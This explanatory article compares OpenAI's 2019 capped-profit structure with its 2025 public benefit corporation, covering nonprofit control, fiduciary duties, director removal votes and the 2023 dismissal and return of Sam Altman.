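# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit structure and its 2025 replacement: which safeguards were kept, weakened, dropped or added

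## What were the two structures, and what were the safeguards for?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., and that nonprofit has headed the organisation ever since. Between 2019 and October 2025 the nonprofit ran a "capped-profit" company, whose investors and employees could earn profits up to a limit, with any profit beyond that going to the nonprofit. On 28 October 2025 the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, which has ordinary shares and no cap, and the nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation.

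Under both structures, OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This mission can require slower or less profitable choices than a business would make, so in 2019 OpenAI adopted safeguards meant to stop investors from overruling the mission. The 2025 structure has its own terms for the same purpose.

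### Why a charity went looking for investors

An ordinary company raises capital by selling shares, which entitle the buyer to part of its profits and usually to a vote. OpenAI, Inc. is a charity and had no shares to sell. Its founding certificate, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's registry of charities, rules out capital stock and irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to charitable purposes. No director, officer or other private person may benefit from its income or assets. If the charity closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for public use. Donors could therefore fund research and get a tax deduction, but they could not receive a share of what the research earned.

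There were also no shareholders to elect the board. Under the bylaws in the same filing, the board elects and removes its own members, so nobody outside it could vote them out.

OpenAI's founders at first thought donations would be enough. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in February 2018 and later sued the organisation, had pledged $1 billion. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) maintained that Musk never came close to honouring the pledge, and that research had made even that sum look small. Work on the video game Dota had shown that a general learning algorithm kept improving with more computing power, with no obvious limit. In 2018 the remaining leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. Salaries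 for the few people able to do the work were also rising.

Donations fell far short of this. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists contributions of $33.6 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2020. At the 2019 rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 300 years. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI was by then raising money through the new company and had less reason to seek donations. But even Musk's full pledge would have covered only a tenth of the estimate.

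Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which had a structure to defend when it gave them. But Musk, its opponent, agreed that it needed billions. According to a timeline that OpenAI later published, he told the organisation in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". When OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company the following March, it explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money and still serve the mission.

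### What commercial capture means

Investors want a profit. Commercial capture occurs when the financial interests of investors or insiders, rather than the charitable mission, determine what the organisation does.

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn several billion dollars in its first year, but its safety staff ask for six more months of testing because the model may help criminals break into computer systems. The delay would serve the mission, but investors, as well as employees and executives who own part of the company, would lose money, and a competitor might win customers in the meantime. If OpenAI releases the model on schedule to avoid those losses, it has put money ahead of the mission. This is capture even if nobody broke a rule and the model later proves harmless.

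It can also happen while the charity keeps all its legal powers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. OpenAI gives a different account. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that there was no support for the claim that employees had rallied to Altman to protect their stakes. The motives remain in dispute, but the board had the authority to dismiss Altman and could not make its decision last. A comparison of legal terms therefore has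 to include what people did under them.

### The 2019 arrangement

OpenAI kept the charity and put a business underneath it. The business was a limited partnership, which has two classes of owner. A general partner manages the firm and is liable for its debts. Limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but they do not manage the firm and can lose no more than their stake.

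The nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and investors and employees were the limited partners. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article on a Columbia law blog, explains that the nonprofit held this role through a subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC. The nonprofit's directors chose one another and ran the partnership through the subsidiary. Investors had no vote in choosing the directors. In March 2019 there were eight directors: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the company, and five people who did not. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had its own capped stake, which it had received in exchange for assets it transferred to the partnership.

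Four years later OpenAI changed the legal form but kept the principle. A limited liability company shields all its owners from its debts and lets them decide in a contract, the operating agreement, who manages it and who receives what. OpenAI formed one such company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in December 2022 and converted the partnership into another, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the next month. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit still controlled the business through OpenAI GP LLC. Here, "the capped-profit company" means the partnership and its successors.

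### The 2025 arrangement

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Otherwise it is like any other corporation and can sell shares, give them to employees and list them on a stock exchange.

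OpenAI Group's public benefit is the nonprofit's mission. The Foundation's directors appoint OpenAI Group's directors through special shares that only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI calls these shares Class N common stock and gives the Foundation the sole power of appointment for as long as it keeps them. Microsoft, the other investors and the employees appoint no directors, but they and the Foundation share in the profits in proportion to their holdings, without any cap. In what OpenAI calls the recapitalization, ordinary shares replaced the old capped interests, and the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps.

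OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of ownership at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies some $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The percentages show how the owners share the company's gains, but the power to appoint the board comes only with the Class N stock. A charity with about a quarter of the financial interest therefore chooses the directors. In the example of the delayed model, the other owners, who hold nearly three quarters, would bear most of the cost of waiting.

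OpenAI again said it needed the change to raise money. Rivals could offer investors and employees conventional shares, while OpenAI could offer only an unfamiliar kind of stake with capped returns. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined for that reason. Investors in the latest rounds had insisted on the right to escape some funding commitments or take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. This is awkward for OpenAI's case because the investors whom the 2019 terms were supposed to restrain had bargained for an end to some of those terms. The nonprofit's board was not necessarily wrong to agree. A charity that cannot pay for computing has little influence over how anyone builds AGI, and the board may well have judged the trade worthwhile.

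The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had their own concerns. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted the public safety mission to take priority over the new company's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly in the exchange (Delaware News, 2025). Both offices obtained written commitments before they let the transaction proceed.

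### Timeline

- 8 December 2015: OpenAI, Inc. comes into existence as a Delaware nonprofit.
- 9 April 2018: OpenAI issues its Charter.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, which it had formed the previous September.
- 28 December 2022 to 23 January 2023: the business moves from a limited partnership into limited liability companies.
- December 2024: OpenAI announces a plan for a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control.
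- 5 May 2025: in a post on its structure, OpenAI (2025) reverses that part of the plan, and the nonprofit is to stay in control.
- 28 October 2025: the recapitalization closes, as the board's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announces the same day.

### The four safeguards

*An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, describes OpenAI's older structure as a way to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose". The structure relied mainly on four features to do this, and the delayed model illustrates the purpose of each.

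Nonprofit control put the decision in the hands of the nonprofit's directors. The duty to put the mission ahead of profit let them order six more months of testing even if the delay reduced investors' returns. Directors with a financial stake in the company could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The profit caps were meant to reduce the financial motive for an early release. An investor who had already reached the cap would gain nothing more from one, although an investor still far below it would want the revenue as much as any shareholder does. OpenAI also excluded AGI from its commercial licences, so that a partner such as Microsoft would have no claim on the most valuable and most dangerous technology. This exclusion does not appear in the March 2019 announcement and belongs to OpenAI's dealings with its commercial partners.

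The four safeguards depended on one another. Without nonprofit control, investors with capped returns could still have pushed for a release until they had collected their maximum. The voting rule was also needed, because otherwise directors who might profit personally from the decision could have made it.

### Which documents are public

The evidence for the 2019 terms is patchy. OpenAI's announcement quoted a few passages from its paperwork for investors and employees, and most of what outsiders know about the partnership agreement comes from such excerpts, OpenAI's summaries and court filings. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI said it had required the partnership agreement to put OpenAI's charitable purposes ahead of maximising profits for the other participants.

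The trial exhibits from Musk's lawsuit in techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* include a term sheet for OpenAI LP that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and stated that the nonprofit's directors owed duties only to the nonprofit. A term sheet is a summary for prospective investors, and this one predates the announcement by a little over six months, so the final agreement may have differed. But the donation warning appears almost word for word in the limited liability company's later operating agreement, which suggests that OpenAI kept at least some of the language. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, read the term sheet and said it described a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

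The trial did not settle who had read it correctly, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The exhibits are available, but there was no verdict on whether OpenAI kept its early promises.

The record for 2025 is much better. Anyone can read OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which is 30 pages long according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post by a company-formation firm. The memorandum with California and Delaware's Statement of No Objection are also public in full. Several of the contracts and internal rules that put these documents into practice are not public. One of these contracts gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews safety practices and can halt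 a model's release, a right of approval over OpenAI Group's actions on safety. Another, the Support and Services Agreement, requires OpenAI Group to supply the nonprofit with staff and technology.

In a review of the first ten months, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the committee's approval right, the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the standard by which OpenAI Group's board judges a director independent. It also pointed out that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. This omission matters because OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but must also weigh shareholders' interests on other business. Whether they weighed those interests when deciding about the delayed model would depend on which kind of decision they thought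 they were making.

A stock market listing might fill some of the gaps, because American securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their material contracts. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing in June 2026 but had not decided whether or when to go ahead.

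## Does the nonprofit still control the company?

The nonprofit still decides who sits on the company's board, but it no longer runs the company. Until October 2025, the nonprofit's directors could make any business decision. The company, OpenAI Group, now has its own board to make those decisions. OpenAI describes both arrangements as control, saying that the nonprofit "continues to control" the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the change "a significant downgrade" from the "management-level control" of the old structure. But it rates the result well above OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder.

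### Managing a business and choosing its managers

As general partner, the nonprofit could sign contracts for the business, borrow money, set budgets, and hire or dismiss the chief executive. The limited partners could not overrule it unless the partnership agreement let them. The nonprofit kept these powers as manager of the later limited liability companies. Its directors left daily business to the executives, as most boards do, but the executives got their authority from the nonprofit, which could reverse any of their decisions.

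This power did not depend on how much of the company the nonprofit owned. Its stake was only about 2% in November 2023, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites.

A corporation's board of directors manages the business. Shareholders influence it mainly by electing the board and voting on a few major decisions, such as mergers. At OpenAI Group, the Class N stock gives the Foundation alone the power to choose directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. The Foundation can veto certain charter changes and major sales, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Outside those areas, the Foundation cannot give the company orders. For example, it cannot sign a contract in OpenAI Group's name or cancel one that OpenAI Group has signed.

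In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after President Trump had ordered an end to the government's contracts with Anthropic, a rival AI company. The nonprofit's directors managed the business under the 2019 structure, so they could have turned the deal down. Under the 2025 structure, the decision belonged to OpenAI Group's board unless it counted as a safety and security matter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee had reviewed the deal.

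If the committee had no say, a Foundation that disliked the deal could only have threatened to replace OpenAI Group's directors, a drastic way to stop one contract. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have been threatening to replace themselves. In practice, they could have voted against the deal as OpenAI Group directors. But OpenAI Group's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, which the nonprofit's directors did not have to do when they managed the business.

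At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor answered that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the oversight that OpenAI had promised the two attorneys general. Taylor may have been describing only the nonprofit's role in research, since the question was about research staff. Even so, his description would have been strange before October 2025, when the nonprofit legally managed the whole business. Nearly a year after the restructuring, the nonprofit had not appointed a chief executive of its own.

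### Dismissing the chief executive

Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of Altman's dismissal, the board had six directors in November 2023, and a majority of them could add or remove a member. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman as both chief executive and director.

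The chief executive now works for OpenAI Group, so its board decides whether to dismiss him. Dismissal has also become harder, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a newsletter item about Musk trial documents that came from Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer. Under bylaws that OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two thirds of the directors who are not employees.

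The newsletter adds that Altman would need only two allies on the board to keep his job, which does not match its own description of the rule. In May 2026 OpenAI Group had seven voting directors, Altman and six outside directors. Four of the six make exactly two thirds, so Altman would have needed three allies, unless the bylaws require more than two thirds. Two more outside directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July. With eight outside directors, dismissing the chief executive takes six votes, so three of them can prevent it. A simple majority of the nine directors would be five, so the new rule raises the requirement by one vote.

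The Foundation can get around this rule if enough of its directors want to. Suppose five of the eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman and three refuse. The motion fails by one vote. The five also sit on the Foundation's board, so they take the matter there. They win over Zico Kolter, the safety committee chair, who sits only on that board. That makes six of the Foundation's ten directors in September 2026, and six is still a majority now that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has joined as an eleventh. If an ordinary majority is enough, the six can remove the three dissenters from OpenAI Group's board. The remaining five outside directors then vote unanimously to dismiss Altman.

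The Foundation still has power over the chief executive, but using it takes more steps. The nonprofit's old board could dismiss the chief executive at one meeting. A divided board would now first have to remove several of its own members from the company's board, in view of investors, staff and the press.

### Who else can remove a director?

OpenAI's structure page correctly states that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but the Foundation is not the only one that can remove them. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but only the "power and authority" to remove them. The summary in Delaware News makes the same distinction. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* mistakenly reported that the Foundation had the sole power to do both.

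The other power to remove directors is in Article V of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which the company filed on 28 October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote but, except for the Foundation, they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, the organisers would need 66.7% from shareholders who together hold 74%. About 90% of those shareholders' votes would have to favour removal (66.7 ÷ 74). The vote could not pass without Microsoft's 27%, because the remaining shareholders, who are investors and current and former employees, hold only 47%. Even with Microsoft's support, the organisers would need about 84% of that remaining group's votes.

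The existing owners' percentages fall each time OpenAI Group issues new shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3% if all that money bought new shares. OpenAI has not published the figure. The table assumes that Microsoft's stake shrinks in the same proportion as the Foundation's.

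| Foundation's stake | Microsoft's stake | Share of all non-Foundation votes needed for removal | Votes available without Microsoft or the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 27% | 90% | 47% |
| 22.3% (estimate after March 2026) | 23.1% | 86% | 54.6% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 83% | 59.2% |
| 16% | 16.6% | 79% | 67.4% |

Diluting the Foundation's stake to 20% would make removal easier, but the other shareholders would still need Microsoft's votes. They would no longer need them once the Foundation and Microsoft together held less than a third of the votes. If the two stakes stayed in their October 2025 proportion to each other, that would happen when the Foundation's stake fell to a little over 16%.

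All this assumes one vote per share, which may be wrong. Not For Private Gain's summary refers to "shareholders" without naming the classes of stock that vote. The certificate authorises roughly 17.9 billion common and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, which does not give their voting rights. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must approve any new stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", except for some issues of Class B common stock. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no such vote, so Class B may be the class whose votes count for removal too.

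With the October 2025 shareholdings, the other holders would still need Microsoft's votes for a removal even if the Foundation's ordinary shares did not count. Without Microsoft, they would have 47 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or 63.5%, which is less than two thirds. If Microsoft's shares did not count, the Foundation would have 26 of 73 points, or 35.6%, and could block a removal alone. Low turnout might also help the Foundation. If the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast rather than of all shares, the Foundation could block a removal alone whenever more than 22% of the shares went unvoted.

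The Foundation could weaken this defence by selling its ordinary shares. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it could sell them all and still control the board through its Class N stock. That is true of appointments, but the ordinary shares also let the Foundation vote against removing directors, and a sale would transfer those votes to the buyers. If the Foundation had sold its entire stake under the October 2025 ownership split, employees and investors other than Microsoft would have held 73% and could have removed directors without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to philanthropy and will probably have to sell some shares to pay for it.

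With a successful vote, shareholders could remove three directors from a board of nine in a year. They could not choose the replacements, because only the Foundation can appoint successors. Removing a majority would take at least two rounds in separate twelve-month periods, and by then the Foundation would have refilled the first three seats.

The power is therefore of little use for taking over the company, but shareholders could use it to intimidate individual directors. Not For Private Gain warns that they could target directors they think care too much about the mission. A director who expects to be removed for delaying a profitable model may be less willing to delay it. This risk seems modest for now because the vote required is so large. It would grow if the Foundation's stake shrank a great deal or if Microsoft sold its shares to investors who wanted a more commercial board.

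### The dismissal of November 2023

No one is known to have tried to remove a director of OpenAI Group in this way. The nonprofit's board did use its older power against Altman.

On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book.

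The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Fortune (2023) reported that Greg Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president, had not known about the meeting. The other directors removed Brockman from the board too, and he resigned from the company. Four directors remained: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

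The four had done everything legally necessary. They were a majority of the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit managed the company. Microsoft had no vote and could not replace them, and neither could the employees or the other investors, some of whom considered a lawsuit.

But the directors could not make anyone stay at OpenAI. Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, pressed it to rehire Altman and Brockman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati had earlier complained to the board about Altman's management, but her signature was the first on the employees' letter. Sutskever,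 who had told Altman he was fired, also signed it.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a long fight or the company's collapse would have cost many of them a large sum they expected soon. How much this influenced them is disputed, and they had other reasons to object, including the board's refusal to explain the dismissal.

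Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and "huge pressure from investors". Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Altman regained his own seat only later (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

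The directors could have refused to take Altman back. But they might then have controlled a company with few staff, while Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, carried on the work with the same people and without a charity having any say over it. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that taking Altman back was the smaller loss. The employees and Microsoft never had to challenge the board's authority, because they could make using it more harmful to the mission than giving in.

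Another explanation puts more of the blame on the board. Witnesses at the 2026 trial accused it of following bad legal advice, but experts who spoke to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Even so, the board had no explanation ready for the staff and had not secured the support of its own interim chief executive. A better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side, but it would still have faced Microsoft's job offers and the threat to the share sale.

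The 2025 voting requirement probably would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. Three of the six directors at the time were not employees, and all three wanted him out. If only their votes had counted, they could have dismissed him without Sutskever, whose vote they needed under the old rule. The requirement makes dismissal harder today because Altman is now the only employee on the board.

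The Class N stock would not have helped the directors in the days that followed either, since it gives the Foundation no power over employees or suppliers. Transformer reports that Microsoft has since given up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI is freer to use other suppliers. But OpenAI also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032. Employees now own ordinary shares with no limit on their value, so they may have more to lose from a crisis than they did in 2023.

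### Was the nonprofit's control only nominal?

Five months before his dismissal, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, quote this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's assessment, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." If Ord is right, the recapitalization took little from the nonprofit, because its control over the company was already mostly nominal. Transformer similarly describes the nonprofit under the new arrangement as "still technically controlling" the business through directors "who largely defer to Altman".

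Ord's remark fairly describes how the episode ended, but it is too broad as a judgement on the nonprofit's powers. The board failed at an especially difficult task, removing a popular chief executive without warning or explanation. Refusing to sign a particular contract, or ordering longer testing of a model, would have been much less likely to make 700 people threaten to resign. The nonprofit could make decisions of that kind directly until October 2025. Outside safety and security, it now has to rely on OpenAI Group's board to make them. The recapitalization therefore removed a useful power, even if the power to dismiss Altman had turned out to be weak.

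Those who think the new powers are substantial point out that outside investors have little say over the board. Microsoft cannot appoint any directors, though in an ordinary company a shareholder with its 27% stake could expect to influence the choice of directors and might well have seats on the board. A buyer who acquired every share outside the Foundation's 26% would still face a board chosen by the Foundation, and could remove only a third of it each year. The Foundation's right is also broader than the one that protects Anthropic's mission. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's entire board, while at Anthropic, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an independent trust appoints a majority of the directors and the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

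In February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. According to a B2BLocal report that month, such rights could let the nonprofit's board overrule large backers such as Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

But protecting the company from investors does not necessarily protect the mission. The Financial Times noted that companies often use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock will strengthen them against shareholders like Microsoft and do little for the charity. Executives and employees, as well as investors, can exert pressure to put commercial interests first, and in 2023 the staff's threat to leave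 did the most to defeat the board. The Foundation depends on its directors' judgement and nerve to resist that kind of pressure, and nobody outside its board can vote to replace them.

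## When must the mission come before profit?

Until October 2025, the mission had to come before profit in every decision. OpenAI Group's directors now have to put it first only on safety and security issues, and they balance it against other interests elsewhere. The change makes little difference to decisions about dangerous models, but it could matter a lot for decisions about advertising or lobbying.

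### The 2019 rule

When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it said the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. A fiduciary obligation is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, which the managers of an ordinary business owe to the business and its owners. Every OpenAI investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Big purple boxes at the start of their paperwork stated these terms.

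The limited liability company's operating agreement kept the rule that the mission comes before profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the two attorneys general, quotes the agreement as saying that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

The company could still sell products for a profit, and the board could approve a lucrative deal because the money would pay for research. But if a deal harmed the mission, no return to investors could justify it.

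The board came close to applying the rule in its most extreme form in November 2023. During the dispute over Altman's dismissal, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". The exchange appears in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), who find that the board had no fiduciary duty to avoid harming investors. The director was therefore probably right about the law, although a director who said this at an ordinary company would risk a lawsuit.

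Directors could apply the duty, however strict, only to decisions they knew about. The board learned of ChatGPT's release afterward, according to a press account that Fried and Reiter cite. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's expert witness, Schizer, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. He assumed that Molo could prove the allegation, and the jury never ruled on it.

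### How Delaware law allowed it

A Delaware corporation could not have made the same promise so easily. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and the corporation generally cannot waive the duty of loyalty.

Partnerships and limited liability companies have much more freedom, because Delaware treats them largely as contracts among their owners. The agreement can expand, restrict or eliminate the duties that managers would otherwise owe. It cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which prevents one party from exploiting gaps in the agreement to deprive the others of what they bargained for.

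As general partner, the nonprofit would normally have owed duties to the limited partners. OpenAI's agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of those duties, and investors accepted this by signing. If the board had delayed the model in the earlier example by six months, an investor who lost money would have had few grounds to sue. The investor could still have sued if the company had withheld a payment the contract promised.

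The nonprofit's directors already had a duty to the mission because they ran a charity. The operating agreement gave the business a matching duty, so the directors did not have to serve a different purpose when they managed the company.

### The 2025 rule

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires OpenAI Group's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but it does not rank the three. Fried and Reiter suggest that directors could weight them equally, or give profit 20% and the others 40% each. Directors could also give profit 80%. No board really calculates like this, but the examples show how much freedom directors have.

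Latsonas (2026) points out in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what balancing requires. Under the statute, directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a description that fits few decisions.

Fried and Reiter warn investors that the balancing rule lets directors sacrifice profit. Critics of the restructuring worried about the opposite. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* objected that a public benefit corporation's board may choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed it. Both are right, because the law leaves the choice to the directors. A director who favoured investors at the mission's expense broke a duty under the 2019 rule, but probably breaks none under the balancing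 rule.

The Foundation can replace directors who favour profit too much, but, as Not For Private Gain argued in its letter, their successors would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission and might make the same decision. The group therefore wanted OpenAI Group's certificate to put the mission first on every issue, as the operating agreement had.

The attorneys general obtained a requirement that the mission come before profit in one category of decisions. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", Article III of the certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The article also protects directors and officers from liability for complying, so shareholders who lost money because the board delayed a dangerous model could not recover it from the directors.

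For these decisions, the 2025 wording is at least as strict as the old wording. The old operating agreement ranked the mission above profit, but directors could still choose the more profitable of two equally safe plans. The 2025 certificate bars directors from considering investors' returns at all when making these decisions.

Neither rule guarantees caution, though. Directors may sincerely believe that an early release serves humanity because the model will help doctors, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. They may also think that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research. A board that mainly wanted the money could give the same mission-based reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

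Fried and Reiter also doubt that giving directors so much power to override investors is good for the mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales in Israel. Unilever, which owned the company, then gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. They see a similar failure at OpenAI in 2023, since Altman stayed and researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left. Two cases are not much evidence, and in both the directors attempted something drastic against a stronger opponent. The argument has less force against a less drastic step, such as ordering the company to test a model for longer.

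### Four decisions under both rules

How often the mission must come first now depends on what "safety and security" means. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the phrase includes all actions and decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. The memorandum does not list the subjects the phrase covers.

| Decision | 2019 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
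| Releasing a model that could help criminals break into computers | Mission first | Mission only |
| Lobbying against a bill that would require safety audits | Mission first | Unclear |
| Selling advertising in a chatbot | Mission first | Balancing, unless the advertising creates a safety problem |
| Supplying models to the armed forces | Mission first | Unclear, and may depend on the use |

Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Campaigning for cheaper electricity for data centres is surely ordinary business, but lobbying on a bill about safety audits is harder to classify. The bill concerns the safety of OpenAI's models, but directors could argue that their decision is about political spending, not model safety. If they are right, they may consider what the audits would cost shareholders. Under the 2019 structure, they would have had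 to ask whether the bill was good for humanity.

Advertising shows most clearly how the rules differ. Under the 2019 rule, the company needed a mission-related reason to sell ads, such as paying for free access or research. OpenAI Group's directors can approve ads partly because they will make shareholders richer. A chatbot that carries ads may earn more when people spend longer talking to it, which could tempt its designers to encourage unhealthy dependence.

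That design choice might count as a safety issue even if selling advertising does not. Shortly after the recapitalization, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article, which Fortune (2025) carried, gave the example of a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

The dangers of military work vary as much. Using a chatbot to summarise procurement rules creates few new dangers, but using it to choose targets creates many. OpenAI could also interpret "safety" as the model's reliability, or more broadly as the safety of the people the army might kill. The public does not know which meaning OpenAI applied to its Pentagon deal.

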